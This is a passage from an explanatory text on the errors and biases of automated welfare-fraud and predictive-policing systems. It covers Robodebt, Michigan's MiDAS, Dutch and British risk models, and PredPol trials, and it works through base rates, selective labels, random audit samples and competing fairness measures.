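| About 794,000 | debts raised against some 526,000 people, some of whom had more than one |
| 433,000 | "victims", in a count by the minister Bill Shorten in 2023 |
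| 381,000 | people who had paid something and were due a refund |
| About 125,000 | people who registered for a share of the latest settlement |

Shorten's count of 526,000 comes from The New Daily (2023). It is consistent with the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which refers to more than 500,000 victims.

In 2020, the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The Commission puts the refunds at A$746 million and the debts written off at A$1.751 billion "in total". Other accounts give A$1.76 billion for debts cancelled or refunded, so the Commission's A$1.751 billion probably includes the refunds. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's overall cost at more than A$2.4 billion,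 roughly the sum of A$1.76 billion and the two class action settlements.

The first of those settlements distributed about A$112 million in 2022. Lawyers for the recipients appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026, along with A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Compensation averages about A$3,800 per registered person. In October 2026 the agency said people who chose a fixed payment could expect the money between then and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

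The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two of them, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services in 2015. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions made during its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient. In March 2026, the Attorney-General told parliament that all investigations arising from the Royal Commission were complete.

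### The same rule in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake. Its MiDAS system decided fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. According to the court in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, the system spread a person's quarterly income across the weeks of the quarter. If the result conflicted with the person's benefit claim, the system sent a questionnaire.

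If someone did not reply within 10 or 14 days, MiDAS treated this as proof of intentional fraud as well as of a debt. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person denied any intent to deceive. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that MiDAS had no programming that could determine intent. One woman who did not reply received a demand for US$34,475, of which US$28,380 was a penalty.

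The usual figure for the system's error rate is 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it comes from a state review of some of the 53,633 fraud cases the system had flagged, and the Associated Press (2017) specifies that it applies to cases the computer decided alone. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that in the full review, reviewers reversed 85% of 40,195 fraud findings by the computer alone and 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken part. The overall rate was about 70%, excluding cases that people had already appealed.

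A person wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have owed money. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. Some findings were reversed only because the agency lacked evidence. Where it had averaged someone's wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not.

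Staff involvement could not fix the rule, because staff sometimes applied it themselves. Partway through the review, averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Those cases had a lower reversal rate, which may reflect better judgment by staff or a different mix of cases.

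### A discrepancy is a reason to ask

Data matching does find real overpayments. Michigan's reversed fraud cases included thousands of them. The Royal Commission accepted that some Robodebt recipients owed money, and that people with irregular work who had to report every fortnight found it hard to avoid mistakes. An agency that never compared its records with the tax office's would miss these overpayments and the much rarer cases of deliberate fraud.

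The amount an agency collects is a weak defence, though, because wrong demands bring in money too. Robodebt collected about A$750 million before the government had to return it. In November 2026, the Australian tax office paused its "nudge" letters to employers about unpaid pension contributions after critics compared them to Robodebt. *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026) reports that the office responded that it had collected A$2.2 billion in liabilities. That figure doesn't show how many letters went to employers who owed nothing.

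Data matching can justify only asking a person about their earnings. Suppose a second person earns A$1,000 a fortnight all year, claims benefit for half the year and reports no earnings. The tax office has A$26,000 on record, exactly as it does for the honest worker in the earlier example, and both people reported earning nothing while on benefit. Only the second person has been overpaid. No calculation from the yearly total can distinguish the two cases, but payslips can show who was earning while on benefit.

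A discrepancy is a good reason to contact the employer, and perhaps the recipient, but a debt needs evidence of what the person earned in the fortnights they received benefits. A finding of fraud needs evidence of intent as well. Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies found by a computer. Failing to answer a letter is poor evidence of debt or fraud, since people also fail to answer when they have moved, did not understand the letter or no longer have their payslips.

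### Checking flagged cases against payslips

The Department of Human Services could have discovered the fault before it sent any notices. It had a list of discrepancies and legal powers to get pay records from employers. To test the rule, it needed to draw a few hundred cases at random, calculate each debt from those records, fortnight by fortnight, and compare the result with the debt the software would have raised. The old manual process handled about 20,000 files a year, so checking 400 would have taken about a week.

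Suppose 240 of the 400 people owe nothing, 100 owe something, and staff can't find records for the remaining 60. Then between 60% and 75% of the debts would be false, depending on the missing cases. With complete records, chance would add an uncertainty of about five percentage points either way. The agency has to report the 60 as unresolved, because counting them as debts would repeat the scheme's mistake. For the 100 real debts, it should compare the amounts with the software's figures and with the cost of recovery. The Commission could not establish how many of the debts Robodebt recovered were too small to cover that cost.

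The 2015 pilots tested whether the process would run, not whether the rule was valid, because they already used the employer's figure to raise a debt when a person failed to respond. The department then expanded the process without properly evaluating the pilots. If an agency counts every undisputed debt as correct, almost any rule will look good in a pilot.

Outside experts can also find such a fault if they can see the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent scrutiny and document the assumptions behind their savings estimates. The government accepted all of its recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

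The department could detect a rule this poor with far fewer than 400 files. Even if only one debt in five were false, checking 20 random files would reveal at least one false debt about 99% of the time. Finding one would not show how common false debts were, but it would be reason enough for the department to hold back the letters and check more files.

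## Running a pilot that measures errors for every group

The department behind Robodebt could have tested its rule by checking a few hundred debts against payslips. A trained risk score is harder to test, because an agency usually learns whether a case was fraudulent only if someone investigated it. The agency therefore doesn't know how many of the people it didn't investigate had done something wrong.

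### Outcomes exist only for people somebody suspected

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A *label* is the recorded outcome of a past case, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". If only suspects have labels, the agency can't count the guilty people it never suspected. The labels also carry old suspicions into the new model. Suppose a city has mostly investigated young men in one neighbourhood. Its records will contain many young men who broke the rules and hardly any older women who did, whatever the real proportions.

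Outcomes may be known for only a small share of the people a system scores, as with Dutch student grants. From 2012 to 2023, the national education agency, DUO, used a risk score to find students who received the higher grant for living away from their parents but actually lived with them. The score depended on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, the designers relied on their "experiences" and "common sense", and DUO never evaluated the system. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examined the system using data on 298,882 students, but had outcomes for only 3,179, about 1%.

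They therefore compared how often DUO classed different students as high risk, instead of how often it was wrong. They also had no individual data on migration background, so they used software that groups students by the three inputs and looks for groups with unusual scores. DUO had classed 50% of students in one group as high risk, compared with 3% in another. Using national statistics, they estimated that 41% of the first group and 10% of the second had a non-European migration background. This is good evidence that suspicion was unequal, but it doesn't show how many of the suspicions were wrong.

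The government stopped using the profile in June 2023, and DUO has since checked students drawn at random, as the minister confirmed in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In November 2024 the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the profile. DUO can learn from the random checks how common misuse of the grant is, which it could not learn from eleven years of targeted checks.

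### Investigating people the model did not flag

The remedy for selective labels is a *random audit sample*, a set of cases drawn by chance, flagged or not, and fully investigated to measure the system's errors. Drawing flagged and unflagged cases separately is usually more efficient, because a single draw would contain very few flagged ones. The investigators should not know which cases were flagged, and should look equally hard at all of them.

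Take the welfare office from the earlier example, with 200,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model flags 9,080 claims and leaves 190,920 alone. The office investigates 400 flagged claims and finds that 140 are fraudulent, so it estimates a precision of 35%. A *confidence interval* gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a sample. For a precision *p* measured on *n* flagged cases, the 95% interval is approximately

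*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which here is 35% plus or minus 4.7 percentage points.

The office also investigates 1,000 unflagged claims and finds four fraudulent ones. That suggests the model missed about 760 fraudulent claims in all, but because the estimate rests on only four cases, the true total could be anywhere from about 210 to 1,950. If the model correctly flagged about 3,200, its detection rate is between 62% and 94%. The office now knows the model's precision fairly well but its detection rate only roughly.

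If the office had found no fraud in its random sample of unflagged claims, it could have estimated an upper limit on the fraud rate with the *rule of three*, the 3/*n* bound applied earlier to the ferry trial. If a share *q* of unflagged claims is fraudulent, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *q*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so if the rate were any higher, the checks would probably have found at least one case.

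| Cases investigated | Margin around a precision of 35% | Highest plausible share of missed cases if none turn up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.75% |
| 1,600 | ±2 points | 0.19% |

The office has to apply this table to each group separately. If one in ten of the 400 flagged claimants is foreign, the estimate of precision for foreign claimants is based on only 40 cases and has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Comparing groups takes even more cases. The office needs around 360 investigated flags from each group to have an even chance of distinguishing a false discovery rate of 33% from one of 40%. It should therefore draw more than a proportional share of cases from small groups and correct for this when it calculates the overall figures.

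An audit sample puts people through an investigation without any reason to suspect them. This burdens them, especially where investigators can demand bank statements or visit homes, and is a reason to start with a check of documents. But a random draw spreads the burden evenly, and without one the agency can't know whether the much larger number of targeted investigations is justified.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

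Amsterdam tested a model more thoroughly than most agencies do before relying on it. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to the city's investigators. In 2019, the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias.

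Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and had the city run tests on its data. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them. Any application with a score above 0.56 counted as "investigation-worthy".

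The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The sample was selective, since more than half of the cases had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

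A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants. Suppose that exactly half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, and that a case with a score of 0.56 had a 56% probability of being one of them. If 7% of applicants were worth investigating, an applicant with the same score would have a probability of about 9%.

In the first test, which had no consequences for applicants, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Since the experts reinvestigated only flagged applications, the test measured wrong flags better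 than missed cases.

To correct the bias, the city *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others when the program learned. Among cases labeled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite for the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so features associated with nationality became less useful for predicting the label.

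In the next round of tests, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality and hadn't checked parents at all. Parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse found that reweighting widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still treat some combinations of groups unfairly, such as women with a migration background.

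The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse, though Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as April to July. The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to deserve investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

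Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which is consistent with the unrepresentative training data. The city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, it would be about 18.3%, a difference of 3.3 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.6. With a pilot of that size, the city could easily miss an important bias or find one that doesn't exist.

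It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse says that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. A better pilot would have randomly assigned applications to the model or a caseworker, and investigators would have checked the flags from both without knowing which had made them. They would also have checked a random sample of unflagged applications. In Amsterdam, an unflagged application reached the investigators only if another staff member became suspicious.

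The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy contract, on a system it had expected to save €2.4 million a year. The model's register entry lists it as out of use but still describes it as better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate.

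### Why one model can be unfair to both groups

Amsterdam tried to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the number of people in that group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only the innocent people in the group. Lighthouse published several measures for the original model, before reweighting. The base rates and detection rates in the last two rows can be calculated from the other rows.

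| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Base rate | about 60% | about 47% |
| Detection rate | about 59% | about 44% |

The model flagged 44% of innocent non-Dutch applicants and 26% of innocent Dutch applicants, so by that measure it was biased against non-Dutch people. But among the people it flagged, a larger share of the Dutch applicants were innocent. Someone who looked only at that share, called the false discovery rate, would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

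Both can be true because the base rates differ. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, about 60 were labelled "investigation-worthy" and 40 were not. The model flagged 35 of the 60 and 18 of the 40. Of every 100 Dutch applicants, it flagged 21 of the 47 with the label and 14 of the 53 without it. A flag was weaker evidence against a non-Dutch applicant, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 compared with 1.7 for a Dutch one. But non-Dutch applicants had a higher base rate, so a larger share of their flags were correct.

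Suppose the city had flagged 50% of the people it was looking for and 35% of the innocent people in both groups. Among 100 non-Dutch applicants, there would be 30 right flags and 14 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 32%. Among 100 Dutch applicants, there would be about 23 right flags and 19 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 44%. By Bayes' rule, equal flagging rates must produce different false discovery rates here, because the people the city was looking for made up a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants.

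If two groups have the same detection rate and the same false positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio in both. If the base rates differ, a flag is therefore more likely to be right in the group with the higher base rate, unless the model makes no wrong flags. To make flags equally likely to be right in both groups, the agency would have to let the detection rate or the false positive rate differ.

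A more accurate model can narrow several gaps between groups at once, although the arithmetic rules out complete equality on every measure. Lighthouse therefore slightly overstates the trade-off by comparing it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Reweighting did not make Amsterdam's model more accurate in that way. It reduced the difference in false positive rates, while the difference in false discovery rates grew substantially.

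So an agency has to choose, and its choice affects who bears the risk of a mistake. Equal false discovery rates make a flag equally reliable in every group, but innocent people in one group may be flagged much more often. Equal false positive rates give innocent people in every group the same chance of being flagged. Amsterdam chose an equal false positive share, which means that the same percentage of each whole group is wrongly flagged, but innocent people in different groups can still face different risks. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 35% chance of a flag, against 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were innocent.

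All these calculations depend on the labels being correct. If caseworkers were too quick to find fault with foreigners in the past, the true base rate for non-Dutch applicants would be lower than 60%, and more flags would be wrong than the calculations show. The base rates in the table are also far higher than in ordinary use. At a base rate of 7%, with the Dutch group's detection and false positive rates, about 89% of flags would be wrong instead of 40%.

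### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam used its model on real people for years before anyone outside the city examined it. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked all its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk and investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores each year. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

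The city's evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than selecting people at random. An AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for Lighthouse Reports called it "essentially random guessing". In a random sample, the city found that 21% of recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or by mistake. If "50% more accurate" means the model's flags were right one and a half times as often as random picks, about 32% of them were right, and about two thirds of the people it flagged had broken no rule.

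Rotterdam's training data had the same fault as Amsterdam's. About half of the people in it were labelled "fraud", compared with 21% in the random sample. Some were in the data because of anonymous tips, or because the city had decided to investigate a particular group. Only 52 were under 27, although a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the model's most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores.

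Lighthouse had the model and the training data, so it could test who got high scores. To isolate the effect of gender, it made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged. In the same kind of test, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch, and migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men.

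Lighthouse could not test whether those higher scores were justified. The city withheld the labels on privacy grounds, so nobody outside it could calculate a false positive rate or a false discovery rate for any group. The city was much better placed to do this, because it had the labels and also chose some recipients for investigation at random. It had written code to check whether the model selected some groups too often, but confirmed that it had not used that code. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after internal assessments found bias that the city could not remove.

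### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sends some unflagged people for review. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. A trained model scores these requests for risk, and staff decide whether to pay the high-risk ones. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff also get a random sample of low-risk requests. They don't see the score and aren't told that the model made the referral, so the model can't sway their decision.

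This is a sound design, but the published results are hard to interpret. The department says that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, and that this sample is half high-risk and half low-risk requests. Even if none of the low-risk requests were fraudulent, the sample's fraud rate would be half that of the high-risk group, so the model could be at most twice as effective. Perhaps the department weighted the sample to represent all requests, but it doesn't say so.

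The assessment compares how often the model refers people in each group with how often staff then refuse them the advance. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral.

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |

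The model clearly works badly for people aged 55 to 65. It refers them far more often, and those referrals are right much less often. The department has promised to retrain it. Nationality is harder to judge, because referrals of foreigners were right about as often as referrals of UK nationals. The false discovery rates were therefore close, but Amsterdam's measure showed a large disparity. If a group is referred 2.27 times as often and about the same share of its referrals are wrong, its members are also about 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly referred.

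The department could not test for most other characteristics, including race and sex, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty told MPs that this may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* The audit of Dutch student grants shows that national statistics can sometimes supply part of the missing information.

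In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) cites classified information as evidence that nationality is "not a risk factor in the model". This is weak reassurance about the results, because Amsterdam's model didn't use nationality either and still wrongly flagged far more foreigners in its first test.

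Readers also can't tell how many innocent people the British model flags. DWP withholds the scale of the model's use in its official record of the system, a second document titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts it at around a million people a year. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's top official, told MPs that staff had refused about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. If both figures are right, about one request in 400 led to a refusal. Schofield also said that the department had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent, so it can't calculate what share of fraud the model finds.

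### Are caseworkers any fairer?

The best argument for these models is that the alternative is a caseworker, who may be biased too. Amsterdam, one of the few places that checked, found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than foreigners. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why we should "hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents", and pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

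A model is also easier to examine. Lighthouse could change one fact about thousands of people and see how their scores changed, which would be impossible with a caseworker. Amsterdam could look for bias before the model affected anyone, and change the training data when it found some. These checks make an unfair model easier to detect, provided the agency keeps the outcomes and lets someone look at them, but they don't guarantee a fair one.

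Amsterdam's results support the argument about auditing better than the argument about fairness. The first version of the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The reweighted version looked fairer than the caseworkers in tests, but in the pilot it erred against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had, and sent more people to investigators. The city learned this only because it kept measuring after the model had passed its tests.

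Some objections don't depend on the comparison and would apply even to a model with equal error rates for every group. The city's Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients, called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart questioned whether a city may judge people by how others behaved in the past.

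The bias remained after the pilot ended because Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, described this as "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias in its human screening but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

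## Preventing a system from confirming its own predictions

Amsterdam ended its pilot before the model could be trained on cases it had flagged. Agencies that keep a model running usually retrain it on recent cases, some of which were investigated because the model flagged them. Each round of retraining makes the selective labels problem worse. If investigators look mainly at the kinds of people the model flags, they find wrongdoing mainly among those people, and the next version of the model flags the same kinds of people again.

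Police forces have long experience of this *feedback loop*. Some predictive software makes *place forecasts*, which flag small areas to patrol during the next shift. Other software produces *person lists*, which rank individuals by their estimated risk of committing violence or becoming a victim of it.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Victims in each district report 40 offences a month, and a patrol discovers another 20 in whichever district it works. The records start with 51 offences in North and 49 in South, a difference due to chance. The software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime.

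In the first month the patrol goes to North, which records 60 new offences while South records 40. North's lead in total recorded offences grows from 2 to 22, so the patrol goes back to North every month after that.

| | Recorded in North | Recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 51 | 49 | 51% |
| After 1 month | 111 | 89 | 56% |
| After 12 months | 771 | 529 | 59% |
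| After 12 months, if victims report nothing | 291 | 49 | 86% |

The police would see the forecast come true every month, because North would record more crime. They would never learn that a patrol in South would have found just as much. The last row applies to offences such as drug possession, which have no victim to report them, so records of these offences mostly show where the police went.

### Oakland's drug records

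In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used police records to demonstrate the problem. In Oakland, California, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. But estimates based on a national health survey suggested drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city.

Lum and Isaac ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold American police forecasts of where crime would occur and later renamed itself Geolitica. The algorithm would have directed police at black residents about twice as often as at white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The researchers then simulated the loop by adding 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent officers. As the simulation ran, the algorithm predicted that a growing share of crime would occur in those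 places.

The 20% was an assumption, and so was the comparison's premise that people use drugs near where they live. Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that drugs were the offence for which independent survey data existed, and that any software trained on uncorrected police records could have the same problem. The study is good evidence of what such an algorithm does with biased records, but it does not measure what PredPol did in any city.

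### How far the loop can go

Police can also divide their patrols in proportion to recorded crime, instead of sending them all to one district. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn containing a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

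If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, and the probability of each value depends only on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. The police could end up sending 80% of their patrols to one of two identical districts, and collecting more data in the same way would not correct this.

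A small real difference in crime between the areas makes the outcome more extreme. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the urn model eventually assigns practically every patrol to B, although B has only 52% of the crime. When the researchers simulated two Oakland areas that should have split patrols about 57 to 43, all the patrols ended up in the first.

"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding more of the discoveries from heavily patrolled districts. Suppose 90 patrols go to A and 10 to B, and each patrol finds one crime. The police keep each discovery from A with a probability of 10% and each one from B with a probability of 90%, which leaves about nine from each district. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the true crime rates, even with PredPol's algorithm, though the results still fluctuated. The correction works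 only if officers are equally likely to discover a given crime in every district. If each patrol searches more people in A, correcting for the number of patrols won't remove the extra discoveries that result.

### Do victims' reports escape the loop?

Developers of software that forecasts where crime will happen reply that it learns mainly from crimes the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler argue in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that any feedback loop would then send police towards places where residents were already calling for help.

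The urn model supports this reply more than Ensign and colleagues' conclusions suggest. If victims' reports and police discoveries carry equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates of 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives B about 54% of patrols instead of nearly all. That is very close to B's 52% share of crime.

But victims' reports may not reflect true crime rates. In the United States, only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, and white victims were less likely to do so than black or Hispanic victims, according to federal figures cited in *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), by the news site The Markup. If North and South have equal burglary rates, but North's residents report 60% of burglaries and South's report 40%, North will seem to have one and a half times as much burglary as South even if no officer patrols there. Correcting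 for patrols can't remove this bias. The Markup also raises the possibility that a police presence leads people to report more crime, in which case the system's predictions would still influence the data used to make new ones.

So victims' reports greatly weaken the loop, but they don't give police an accurate map of crime. Car theft is probably one of the safer offences to forecast, because most owners report it, while drug possession is among the worst.

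### Testing place forecasts in Los Angeles and Kent

The best evidence for place forecasts comes from trials in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared forecasting software with police analysts. The research team included developers of the software. For each 12-hour shift, the software and an analyst each chose 20 boxes of 150 by 150 metres. In "silent" tests, the researchers counted the crimes in these boxes without giving the boxes to officers as patrol targets.

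| Share of crimes that fell inside the boxes | Software | Analyst | Map of the last seven days' crime | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The software did better than the analysts in all three areas, but its precision was still very low. In Southwest Los Angeles it chose about 4,700 boxes over 117 days, and 46 crimes fell inside them. About 99% of the boxes therefore had no reported burglary, car theft or theft from a car during their shift.

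In a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions, a daily lottery decided whether officers received a map made by the software or one made by an analyst. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. With an average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the software's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. Brantingham and Mohler, who worked on the trial, later acknowledged with Valasik that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did.

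Brantingham and colleagues also examined arrests during the trial. Black, Latino and white people made up similar shares of those arrested on software days and analyst days. Boxes chosen by the software had about twice as many arrests as boxes chosen by analysts, but they also had so much more crime that arrests per crime were similar or lower. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly.

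This is reasonable evidence that the software did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. It doesn't show that either map was fair, and it leaves out stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The software learned only from burglary and car crime, so the trial did not test the feedback loop for drug crime that Lum and Isaac simulated.

The Los Angeles police used PredPol for years but learned little about its results, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. They dropped it in April 2020, citing the cost (The Next Web, *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias*, 2020).

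### Plainfield's 23,631 forecasts

The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the same company's software but hardly used it, so its forecasts could be tested with little influence from patrols. Normally, when officers patrol a box and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented a crime. In Plainfield, officers visited the box during the forecast shift in only 129 of 23,760 cases, and they said even those visits were coincidences.

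The Markup's Sankin and Mattu found in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* that fewer than 100 of the other 23,631 forecasts, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the right type, place and time. They had enlarged the boxes slightly in the software's favor.

That figure could not have been high, because the base rate was so low. The software made 80 forecasts a day in a city with about one reported crime a day of the types it covered. Even if every crime had matched exactly one forecast, only 1.4% of the forecasts would have been right.

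The share of crimes that the software anticipated, 34 out of 336 or 10%, is more informative. The Markup describes the software as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but doesn't calculate how many crimes random guesses would have anticipated. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether 10% is a good result. In Southwest Los Angeles, for example, 4.7% was nearly five times what random boxes achieved.

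Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a company known for gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, but said it had not bought the prediction model's source code.

### A risky street and the people in it

Low precision is easier to accept when a system flags a place rather than a person. Crime clusters by location. One study cited by The Markup found that half of Seattle's reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of its blocks. It makes sense for officers to patrol such blocks when they have time, and a wrong forecast does little harm if they only walk or drive around.

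A forecast about a place is hardly any evidence against a particular person there. Suppose a box has a 1% chance of a burglary during a shift, and 200 people pass through it. Even if any burglar is sure to be one of the 200, the chance that a particular passer-by is about to commit a burglary is 1 in 20,000. Officers who stop people because they are in the box will almost always stop people who are not about to commit a burglary. Any drugs they find will make the area look more criminal in the records, although the forecast was about burglary.

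### Chicago's list of people

In late 2013, a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing further crimes. McDaniel was on the force's Strategic Subject List, which was meant to help reduce gun violence.

Base rates are a serious problem for such lists because killings and shootings are rare even among people at high risk. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the Chicago list, which contained 426 people, for the research organisation RAND. The model estimated each person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from the number of homicide victims among the people they had been arrested with.

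Over the next year, three of the 426 people on the list (0.7%) died by homicide. That was far above the rate for the average resident, but 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims were not on the list. Police arrested nine people on the list (about 2%) for a shooting.

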